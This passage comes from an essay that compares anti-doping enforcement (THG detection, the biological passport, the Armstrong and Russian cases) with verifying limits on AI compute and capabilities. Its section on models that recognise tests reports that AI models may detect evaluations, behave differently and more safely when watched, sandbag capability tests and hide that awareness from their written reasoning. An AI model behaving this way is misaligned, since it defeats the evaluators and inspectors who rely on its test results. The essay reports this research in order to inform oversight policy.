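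USADA had its first positives 109 days after receiving the syringe, whereas getting to that point with EPO took more than a decade. THG was chemically easier to detect because the human body doesn't make it, so any trace proves doping. But nobody was looking for it, and without Graham the laboratory might have kept missing it for years. Catlin had some warning that underground chemists were at work. In 2002 his laboratory had found norbolethone, a steroid from the 1960s that no company had ever sold, in an athlete's urine. His staff also kept a binder of peaks that matched no known drug, with several dozen still to be investigated.

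### Banning what nobody has made yet

Dwain Chambers, a British sprinter, gave a sample containing THG on 1 August 2003, when THG was not named on the banned list. A panel banned him for two years anyway. It held that THG was related chemically and in its effects to gestrinone, which was on the list, according to The Independent's *Athletics*.

The current list has the same kind of catch-all. WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code International Standard Prohibited List 2026* (2025) names dozens of anabolic steroids, now including THG, and then adds "other substances with a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)", so a slightly altered steroid is still prohibited. A broader class, S0, covers any drug that no government has approved for treating people and that doesn't fall under another class. WADA added S0 in 2011, and under it a panel doesn't have to decide whether a new compound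 improves performance, as German Sport University Cologne's *Non-approved substances* explains.

These clauses let a panel punish an athlete once a laboratory has found the drug, but they don't help the laboratory find it. Chemists could modify testosterone or progesterone into an "almost limitless" number of steroids, according to *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens*. The paper describes a possible solution, in which the laboratory exposes living cells to the sample and checks whether anything in it activates the receptor through which such steroids work. This test can show that an unknown steroid is present, but chemists must still identify it.

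Drug companies can shorten the delay by sharing a new medicine with anti-doping scientists before they sell it. Roche, the Swiss maker of a long-acting form of EPO called CERA, worked with these scientists while developing the drug. European regulators approved CERA in 2007, and testers caught riders using it at the 2008 Tour de France. A new drug can also be easier to detect than the old one. Darbepoetin, another long-acting form of EPO, has five sugar chains where EPO has three, and the extra charge makes it easier to distinguish. Skiers from Russia and Spain lost their gold medals from the 2002 Winter Olympics for using it soon after its approval.

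A drug maker's cooperation with testers depends on its having no interest in the cheating. Roche wanted to sell CERA to kidney patients and lost nothing by helping the testers, whereas BALCO's customers were paying for a drug that testers didn't know about. A developer that had found a way around an AI limit would, like BALCO, have a reason to keep it secret.

### Why compute is an imperfect measure

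A compute cap uses training FLOP as a proxy for what a model can do. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) identifies compute, algorithms and data as the main drivers of progress, and argues that capping compute alone would let the other two keep advancing. A better algorithm achieves the same ability with fewer FLOP, and the FLOP count doesn't show that improvement.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents three other techniques that weaken the link. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3, a large model that had already been through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems with checkable answers and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult American school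 mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. By DeepSeek's figures, this stage took less than 4% as many chip-hours as training V3.

A developer can also use more compute when the model is answering. When the researchers had the same model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%. They did no further training, so none of this extra compute would have counted toward a cap on training compute.

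The last technique is distillation, in which a weaker model learns from the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek's researchers used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from their best model, to train a much smaller model with 32 billion parameters. It scored 72.6%, against 47.0% when they applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of the same size. The compute for this can be estimated with a common rule of thumb:

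training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text, and the small model trained on them twice, the distillation took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The draft treaty described earlier would not restrict any run below 10²² FLOP.

These results come from a single mathematics contest, and a cap can count some of the compute involved. California's law counts fine-tuning towards a model's total. But it weights a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same as a FLOP of pre-training, and it leaves out the much larger amount of compute used to train the stronger model that a small model learned from.

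### How fast a threshold ages

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was 5 to 14 months. If *h* is the halving time, the compute needed after *t* months is

compute needed at the start × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

That estimate covers only pre-training. In a December 2025 essay, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher looked at models released from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training. He found that the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. He called the analysis quick and possibly mistaken. It also describes developers who are catching up, who can copy published methods and learn from the output of stronger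 models. Progress at the frontier is harder and presumably slower.

A strict cap, however, might lose its effect more slowly than the headline figures imply, because it would keep every training run small. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments and the published literature, they found less than a 100-fold gain. A 100-fold gain over those eleven years would halve the computing power needed for a given result about every 20 months. Most of the rest of the estimated gain seems to come from innovations that help large training runs much more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

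The table applies several of these rates to the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and to its limit of 16 unregistered H100s.

| Compute needed halves every | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches an earlier run of 10²⁵ after | One H100 matches an earlier 16 after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 5.5 years | 6.7 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 months (16-fold a year) | 10 months | 1 year |
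| 2 months (60-fold a year) | 7 months | 8 months |

### Research that fits in a small room

Inspectors may struggle to notice the experiments that lead to better algorithms, because many need little compute. Barnett (2025), whose work Scher cites, examined how much compute was used to develop the innovations behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. About half of the innovations had needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total.

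Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, according to the draft treaty paper, and the treaty would let anyone own up to 16 without registering them. At half their peak speed, eight of them could perform 10²¹ FLOP in about three days using the standard 16-bit number format, or in half that time using a faster, less precise one. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world and calls the amount "effectively undetectable".

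But counting innovations gives a minor refinement as much weight as a breakthrough. Scher also reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer has to test them at scale to learn which ones matter. Those tests need many more chips and are easier to detect. Barnett's finding weakens the case for trying to stop research by monitoring chips, but it doesn't show that a secret group with eight chips could reach the frontier.

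### Can the rule keep up?

All these methods still run on chips, as defenders of compute caps can point out, and this is the best argument for registering chips as well as counting FLOP. Inspectors with access to a registered data centre could look for reinforcement learning, distillation or heavy use of a model at run time, because they know what these are. In this respect the techniques resemble EPO, which everyone knew about before anyone could measure it. A secret algorithm is more like THG, because inspectors would see a legal run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP and have no reason to suspect that it matched a run ten times as large.

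Governments could also lower the threshold as methods improve. To keep a cap from becoming more than twice as loose as they intended, they would have to halve it every eight months on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, or every two or three months on Scher's. WADA updates its list once a year, and California will review its definitions annually too. A cap revised once a year would be 2.8 times too loose by the end of each year with an eight-month halving time, and 16 times too loose with a 16-fold yearly fall. Two rival governments are unlikely to renegotiate a treaty every few months, so the reductions would have to be automatic, or a technical body would need the power to make them.

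Lowering the threshold eventually stops working. If the eight-month estimate is right, the limit for unregistered chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in less than three years, and inspectors would then be looking for single chips. This is why the draft treaty also restricts research. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a halving time of eight months would become nearly seven years at 10%, and the limit would need only occasional revision. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it may be too optimistic. A tenth of the researchers might make more than a tenth of the progress if they kept to the most promising ideas, and AI systems that can do research are easy to copy and hard to find.

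A rule can also name effects instead of inputs, as the catch-all clause does. European law already partly does this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. But the clause worked against Chambers because the laboratory had the drug and scientists could say what it did to the body. An AI inspector would need the model itself and a reliable test of its abilities, and a model that recognises the test may not show all of them. Even so, Scher's list of 28 possible verification measures includes evaluating models for unexplained capability gains. A model that performs far better than expected from its declared compute is a little like a peak in Catlin's binder, in that it should be investigated even though it proves nothing by itself.

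If an insider did hand over a secret algorithm, inspectors might learn to recognise it as quickly as Catlin's chemists learned to recognise THG. But they could not publicise it as he did. THG was useless to athletes once every laboratory had his method, whereas an algorithm still works after its discovery, and sending a description to every inspectorate in the world would risk giving it to everyone who wanted to use it.

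## The Athlete Biological Passport: inferring a violation from its effects

The Athlete Biological Passport is a record of an athlete's blood or steroid values over time. Testers use it to infer doping from its effects on the body, without having to find the drug. This helped fill the gaps left by the urine test for EPO. The passport came into use in 2009 and has since led to more than 180 doping violations, according to *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport*. An AI inspector could try something similar by measuring a model's abilities and investigating any that the developer's declared compute doesn't explain.

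### A normal range for each athlete

Cycling's old haematocrit limit was the same for every man, whatever his natural level. *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping* recounts how Pierre-Edouard Sottas and colleagues at the Lausanne laboratory that had tested the Tour de Suisse riders developed a way to compare an athlete's test results with that athlete's earlier ones.

The blood passport relies mainly on two markers. One is the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. The other is the OFF-score, which combines haemoglobin with the share of reticulocytes, or young red cells:

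OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocytes as a percentage of red cells)

The OFF-score can reveal EPO use after the drug has left the body. An athlete with a haemoglobin of 150 and 1% reticulocytes scores 90. EPO raises haemoglobin, and when the injections stop, the body has more red cells than it needs and makes fewer new ones. If haemoglobin is then 165 and reticulocytes have fallen to 0.4%, the score is 127.

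At an athlete's first test, the software starts from a population range that depends on sex, age, race, type of sport and exposure to altitude, according to *Athlete biological passport*. Statisticians call this starting point a prior. Each new reading then moves the range towards the athlete's own normal level and narrows it.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose haemoglobin averages 148 g/L among men in an endurance sport. The men's personal averages differ from one another with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 8. One man's readings vary around his own average with a standard deviation of 5. After *n* tests, the best estimate of his average is

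estimate = (148/8² + sum of his readings/5²) ÷ (1/8² + *n*/5²)

and the range that should contain 99% of his next readings, if nothing has changed, is

estimate ± 2.58 × √(5² + 1 ÷ (1/8² + *n*/5²))

| Test | Reading (g/L) | Range before the test (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 124 to 172 |
| 2 | 144 | 126 to 160 |
| 3 | 139 | 128 to 159 |
| 4 | 142 | 127 to 157 |
| 5 | 143 | 128 to 156 |
| 6 | 158 | 128 to 156 |

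The software flags the sixth reading. A haemoglobin of 158 g/L is ordinary for a man in this sport and would have passed at his second or third test, but by the sixth there are enough earlier readings to show that it is unusual for him. More tests would narrow his expected range only a little, because his readings vary naturally and the range can never shrink to less than about 13 g/L on either side of his average.

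The real software flags a single reading outside the 99% range, and also a run of up to five readings that together fall outside a 99.9% range, according to *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*. The unit that manages the athlete's passport receives the flag and can ask experts whether the profile has an innocent explanation. Altitude training, hard exercise and blood loss can all change the values. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* reviews many such influences and concludes that the method is fairly robust to them. If the experts find no innocent explanation, the passport can itself serve as evidence of doping. Testers can also use it to decide whose urine to collect and when, as *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* explains.

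Much depends on the experts' judgement. For example, *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* describes the record of a banned athlete who says he is innocent. Of his 43 valid haemoglobin readings between 2014 and 2022, two fell outside his individual range, and neither was close to the limits for the population. One followed a legal blood donation and was later dropped from the case. A clean athlete would have about a 35% chance of at least one outlier in 43 readings, so the other is not remarkable by itself. But two of his reticulocyte readings were also out of range, and experts consider the whole profile. The paper offers physiological explanations for all the outliers.

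### False accusations and missed dopers

A clean athlete's reading falls outside the 99% range about once in a hundred tests. The probability that an athlete outside the range has doped also depends on how many athletes dope and how much doping changes their blood, so it need not be 99%. *Athlete biological passport* seems to treat the percentage as the probability of guilt when it describes findings above 99.8% as "practically proved doping".

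Suppose 100 athletes out of 1,000 dope, and doping raises their haemoglobin by 10 g/L. With the same invented figures, and five earlier clean tests for each athlete, one more test gives these results:

| Width of range | Clean athletes flagged, out of 900 | Dopers flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 45 |
| 99% | 9 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 7 |

With the 99% range, 9 of the 32 flagged athletes are innocent. If only 10 of the 1,000 had doped, about 10 of the 12 flagged would be innocent. Widening the range to 99.9% protects nearly all the clean athletes but misses 93% of the dopers. A clean athlete who takes 20 tests with the 99% range has an 18% chance of at least one flag. This is why a flag starts an inquiry and doesn't lead straight to a ban.

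### Small doses

An athlete who takes less of a drug is harder to catch. If the man in the example used just enough EPO to raise his haemoglobin by 5 g/L, a single test would flag him about 5% of the time. An athlete who was already doping at the first test would also be harder to catch, because the software would treat the doped level as normal.

The passport works well against larger doses. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* reports a trial in which the passport identified 91.3% of the cyclists who received EPO. One of the cyclists it missed had blood values that varied much like those of a cyclist on a placebo. The researchers expected the passport to miss more dopers in real sport, where athletes may take smaller doses and testers don't know when they took them.

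In 2011 Michael Ashenden and colleagues tested the passport against small doses of EPO. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* reports that they gave the drug to ten people and the software flagged none of them. With so small a sample, the true detection rate could be as high as about a quarter, but the result is still poor for a method that sport introduced largely to deal with EPO.

Better markers may help. *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* describes an experiment in which 14 trained people took very small doses of EPO. The activity of nine genes in their blood changed during and after treatment, although one also responded to exercise.

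The passport could be worthwhile even if it catches few people. Athletes who have to keep their doses small gain less from doping, and the count of more than 180 violations leaves out anyone who doped less or stopped out of fear. It is harder to establish whether the passport has deterred doping in this way. Athletics adopted the blood passport in 2011, and Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, compared blood samples from that year's championships in Daegu with samples from the 2013 championships. They expected blood doping to have fallen, but their estimate for endurance athletes went from 18% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two years may have been too short for the passport to take effect, since many athletes would have had only a few readings by then. Race times would be even harder to interpret,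 because shoes, tracks and training methods also change.

### Looking for unexplained gains in AI

Scher describes the closest AI equivalent. Under a treaty that restricts both compute and research, outside evaluators would test new models, and an unexpected rise in ability would suggest that a developer had made forbidden progress in compute or research. The evaluators would need little access to the training itself, but they would still need the model, so the method can't expose an entirely secret project. Because nobody can reliably predict ability from inputs, a surprising result could only prompt an investigation, like a flag in the passport.

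A good test of the idea is the Capabilities Index published by Epoch AI, a research group, which combines many standard tests of AI models into a single score. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record, 169, until the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Epoch AI's newsletter that week reported that the new model had scored 174 and beaten the trend.

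Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154. If that model was typical of the frontier, a trend of 14 points a year predicts a score of about 168 for a model released a year later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above that prediction. The Gemini score alone is uncertain by about 3 or 4 points in either direction, so the difference could be partly noise, but an inspector who allowed only a narrow range around the prediction would have flagged the new model.

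Anthropic had broken no limit, because none existed. Within about a week, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new score. When two rivals' scores jump together, methods may have improved across the industry. But an inspector could not assume this, just as a tester could not assume that a cycling team whose haemoglobin rose together had been to a training camp.

The trend has also changed. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. An inspector who had projected the old rate would have found the frontier roughly 13 points above the projection two years later, and might have suspected every leading developer. An adult's haemoglobin has no such upward trend. Haemoglobin also has a natural unit, whereas an index of benchmarks is a statistical construction, and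 5 points near the top may not mean the same gain in ability as 5 points lower down.

There is also much less data on each developer than on an elite athlete. The medallist's passport had 43 valid readings over less than eight years, all from the same body. A developer might release a few major models a year, and each is a different system, often trained in a new way.

A treaty that stopped frontier development would make the inspectors' job easier. If it froze both compute and research, AI ability should stay about level, and even a modest rise would need explaining. Under a compute cap alone, inspectors could not tell from the scores whether a rise came from a lawful new algorithm or from hidden chips.

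### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

OpenAI has suggested another measure. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, its chief scientist argued that developers should track how well their models predict text. On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

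Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by real text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss. A lower loss means better prediction.

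Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If he is using natural logarithms, as is usual, this range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. He proposes a common limit that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure, because the gain from a better algorithm should show up in the model's predictions. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a personal comment included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural basis for limits.

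The proposal isn't yet a complete rule, though. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### What perplexity misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

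The most basic problem is that loss measures only pre-training, not the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison with o3, which scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

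According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's own graph shows that perplexity scores barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Inspectors who watched only that number would have missed most of the progress in between. Scores then improved sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test with.

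Kaplan also objects that a developer could, at almost no cost, change the training to make the loss look worse without making the model less able. Riders similarly diluted their blood with saline to get under the haematocrit limit. And as with that limit, if all developers shared one perplexity limit, they would know exactly how far they could go.

He also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments of this kind and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The objection comes from a competitor of OpenAI, but the figures for GPT-4o and o3 support its main premise, that a company can gain a great deal after pre-training.

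Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 420. If one developer divides the page into 600 tokens and the other into 700, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.60, and only the second model would have crossed a limit of 0.65. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

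Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. On four yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time gets all four right, with a perplexity of 1.96. A model that gives the right answer 99% on three questions and 40% on the fourth gets one wrong, yet its perplexity is 1.27.

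Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but also track the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This would close the gap that reinforcement learning leaves. But evaluators have to test a finished model's abilities by giving it tasks, which introduces a problem that hardly affects perplexity. They can calculate perplexity from the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed text.

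### Models that recognise tests

Being tested does not change an athlete's blood. The athlete can dilute it or avoid the tester, but this takes some preparation. An AI model may recognise a test from the task itself, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and answer differently on the spot.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The model may not have been sure. If it suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, its suspicion would not distinguish the two, just as a blood marker is useful only if dopers exceed the limit more often than clean athletes do. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already distinguish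 tests from real use with high reliability.

It is less clear how much this awareness changes the results. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own behavioural tests and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

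In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, described experiments that altered a model's awareness of being tested. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed that awareness and decreased when they added it. Ordinary tests may therefore make some models look safer than they are.

These findings concern how models behave, whereas a capability restriction depends on what they can do. There is less evidence that awareness distorts capability scores, but O'Brien notes that models can deliberately underperform on capability tests too. This would make a low score much less useful to inspectors than a high one. Solving a difficult new problem shows that a model has the ability, provided it didn't already have the answer, but a model that fails may be unable to solve the problem or may be underperforming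 deliberately. Scher therefore considers it infeasible at present to establish an upper limit on what a model can do, even with further training designed to draw out hidden abilities.

Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that an Anthropic model has behaved as if it knew about a test without leaving any trace of this in its reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internals. They could then look for signs of awareness that the model doesn't put into words, or suppress the awareness and see whether the answers change. They could also run the same model thousands of times under different conditions, which no doctor could do with an athlete.

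This is probably the best available reply, but the methods are still immature. Anthropic's 43% figure depends on an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states and on a second AI model that scored the findings, and either could be wrong. Anthropic also had complete access to its own model. Inspectors from a rival government would have to ask for similar access, and a developer would have good reason to refuse, because anyone who copied the model's parameters could run it.

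## Lance Armstrong and the Russian whistleblowers: violations revealed by insiders

Inspectors who can't get inside a project may still hear from someone who works there. Insiders revealed some of the biggest doping cases. Lance Armstrong, an American cyclist, won every Tour de France from 1999 to 2005 with the help of EPO, testosterone and blood transfusions. He lost the titles in 2012 because his teammates testified against him, not because he failed a test. In 2014 a Russian runner and her husband exposed doping across Russian athletics. WADA had known of their claims for almost five years without opening an investigation.

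### How Armstrong's team passed the tests

USADA published its evidence in October 2012 in *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility*. Armstrong's lawyer had said in 2005 that he had passed more than 300 tests, and his representatives later raised the number to between 500 and 600. In fact, USADA had tested him fewer than 60 times and cycling's governing body, the UCI, about 215 times. Some of the UCI's tests were probably blood checks that didn't look for any drug. Still, if 275 tests had each had a 1% chance of catching him, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been 94%, and his team kept his chance of being caught much lower than that.

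Most of the team's methods for avoiding detection were simple. For years the UCI had no testing programme outside competitions, and when testers did come, riders who had just used EPO didn't answer the door. Armstrong sometimes stayed at a hotel in the Spanish town of Puigcerdà, where testers were very unlikely to come. The riders injected EPO into a vein in the evening, because it then cleared the body within hours and testers rarely came at night. The urine test compared manufactured EPO with the natural kind, so their doctor, Michele Ferrari, also advised sleeping in altitude tents, which make the body produce more natural EPO. No test could detect a transfusion of a rider's own blood. Cortisone was legal for riders with a medical need, so the team's doctors signed false statements that riders had one.

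The team's staff also usually knew about a test an hour ahead, according to Jonathan Vaughters, a former teammate of Armstrong. A saline infusion to dilute the blood took about twenty minutes, and riders with low readings could be tested first to give the others more time. Once, another teammate, George Hincapie, learned that testers were at the hotel and texted Armstrong, who had recently taken testosterone. Armstrong dropped out of the race.

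Late in his career, Armstrong had to report his whereabouts to USADA. On 24 March 2010 he sent Ferrari's son an accurate calendar for the next two months, but the one he filed with USADA six days later left out four trips. He corrected each entry no more than two days before it applied. A register of AI chips would face a similar problem if owners could report changes late, although moving a data centre is much harder than changing an athlete's travel plans.

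### What broke the case

Several people had spoken up long before 2010. Betsy Andreu, the wife of a teammate, helped a journalist and testified in a civil dispute, and Armstrong called her "vindictive" and "bitter". The Italian rider Filippo Simeoni testified against Ferrari. During the 2004 Tour, Armstrong rode up to him and said, "I can destroy you." None of this led to a doping case against Armstrong.

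Floyd Landis, Armstrong's teammate from 2002 to 2004, started the case. He had tested positive for testosterone at the 2006 Tour and denied doping for years. In April 2010 he admitted it to USADA and described the team's doping programme. Federal prosecutors then began calling riders before a grand jury, a panel that hears evidence in secret to decide whether to bring criminal charges. Associated Press' *'60 Minutes': Lance Armstrong ally testifies cyclist was doping* (2011) reported that Hincapie, one of Armstrong's most loyal friends, was among them. Another teammate, Tyler Hamilton, later told USADA that he was "forced to come in and tell the truth".

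The prosecutors dropped their investigation in February 2012 and gave USADA none of their documents. Their inquiry probably still helped USADA, because a rider who had already described the doping under oath could hardly change his story without risking a perjury charge. USADA did most of its interviews between 15 March and 12 June that year. *Statement From USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart Regarding The U.S. Postal Service* lists 26 sworn witnesses, including 15 riders, 11 of whom had been Armstrong's teammates.

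Six of the witnesses were still racing when they began to cooperate, and each accepted a six-month ban. The usual ban at the time was two years, and the rules allowed a reduction of up to three quarters for substantial help. The deal was generous, but the riders also lost years of results, and five witnesses gave up a chance to ride at the London Olympics. Landis had already served his ban. He later had to agree to repay nearly half a million dollars that he had raised from donors by claiming to be innocent. He had also sued Armstrong on the government's behalf, under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of any money recovered, and received about $1.1 million when Armstrong settled in 2018.

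Many of these witnesses had lied before, which a defence lawyer could have used against them. USADA argued that nearly every rider who dopes denies it at first, so a panel that rejected former liars would hardly ever hear from anyone who knew. USADA also looked for evidence to support their testimony. Four riders remembered Landis telling them the same things before his positive test, when he had no grudge. Bank records showed that Armstrong had paid more than $1 million to a Swiss company that Ferrari controlled, and emails showed the two still working together after Armstrong claimed to have ended the relationship. Seven of Armstrong's blood samples from the 2009 and 2010 Tours contained unusually few young red cells, and an Australian physiologist put the chance of this happening naturally at less than one in a million. A French laboratory's retests of samples from 1999 also indicated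 EPO.

All this is a prosecutor's account, and nobody cross-examined the witnesses, because Armstrong declined a hearing. But he admitted the doping on television in January 2013.

The doping had stayed secret for more than a decade even though dozens of people knew about it. Besides the 11 riders who confessed, USADA had evidence that more than 20 others had doped while on the team. Doctors, a drug courier and other staff knew too.

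### The Stepanovs and WADA

Vitaly Stepanov worked for Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA. In 2009 he married Yuliya Rusanova, a middle-distance runner, who told him that she was in a state-run doping programme and that his agency helped athletes hide positive tests. According to Play the Game's *The Love Affair That Exposed a Doping Crime*, he accused her of lying and she called him an idiot. He came to believe her, and in February 2010, during the Vancouver Olympics, he told WADA officials what she had said. He sent WADA hundreds of emails over the following years.

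WADA did not open an investigation. Its president, Craig Reedie, later said that it had no power to investigate until a new Code took effect in January 2015, according to PBS's *World Anti-Doping Agency leader said he lacked authority to pursue Russia*. But WADA set up a commission in December 2014, in anticipation of the new power, so the old rules can't have been an absolute barrier. Reedie also argued that the couple had needed almost four years to produce corroborated evidence, and dismissed Stepanov's early reports as a "casual connection", as Sports Integrity Initiative reported. Stepanov's account of what his wife and colleagues had told him would not have been enough to convict a national federation, but it was enough to justify an inquiry, and an agency with investigators was better placed to look for corroboration than a junior official in Moscow.

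In 2013 Yuliya Stepanova received a two-year ban for abnormal values in her biological passport. WADA's chief investigator, Jack Robertson, then told her and her husband to contact Hajo Seppelt, a German journalist. The Moscow Times (2016) dates the advice to 2014 and reports that a WADA spokesman confirmed her husband's story. The advice turned out to be good, but it is remarkable that the global regulator sent an informant to a journalist.

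Stepanova began secretly recording athletes, coaches and doctors. The broadcaster ARD showed Seppelt's film on 3 December 2014. DW's *State doping in Russia?* (2014) reported the next day that in the film a marathon runner, Liliya Shobukhova, said she had paid the Russian federation €450,000 to cover up a positive test, and Stepanova accused a leading sports doctor of supplying banned drugs for a fee. WADA appointed its commission eight days after the broadcast. The recordings probably explain the speed, because officials could not easily dismiss them as gossip. Publicity alone had not been enough in 2013, when a British newspaper, the Mail on Sunday, published similar allegations and sent them to WADA but nothing happened.

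*The Independent Commission Report #1* (Pound, McLaren and Younger, 2015) upheld the allegations and recommended that Russian athletes be kept out of international athletics. The couple who made them had left Russia long before. *Top-secret Doping* (Seppelt, 2014) introduced them with their small son and said that they no longer felt safe there. According to Tetrault-Farber (2015), the Russian athletics federation called the claims "a pack of lies" and sued the couple, Seppelt and the broadcaster.

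Stepanova's ban ended in 2015, but the International Olympic Committee would not let her run as a neutral athlete in Rio de Janeiro the next year, saying she did not meet its ethical requirements. Just before the Games, it cleared 278 of the 389 athletes on Russia's list. That August, hackers broke into her account in the WADA database where athletes report their whereabouts, and her family moved again.

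### Rodchenkov's flight

Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the Moscow laboratory that tested Russian athletes, admitted to the commission that he had destroyed 1,417 samples shortly before WADA officials were due to visit. By January 2016 he had left for the United States. In February two former heads of RUSADA died within two weeks of each other. One of them, 52-year-old Nikita Kamaev, had been planning a book about the cover-ups. Play the Game notes that nobody has proved a connection between the book and his death.

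In May 2016 Rodchenkov told The New York Times that he had given athletes a mixture of steroids and helped to swap their urine at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. A few days earlier, Stepanov had said on American television that he had recorded his conversations with Rodchenkov. WADA asked Stepanov for the fifteen hours of recordings the day after the broadcast, a much faster response than in 2010.

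Unlike the Stepanovs, Rodchenkov had helped to run the scheme, so he could describe parts of it that no athlete saw. He also had more to answer for and more to fear. Russia charged him in absentia. He has lived in hiding in the United States, under government protection, while his wife and children stayed in Russia.

### Why most insiders stay silent

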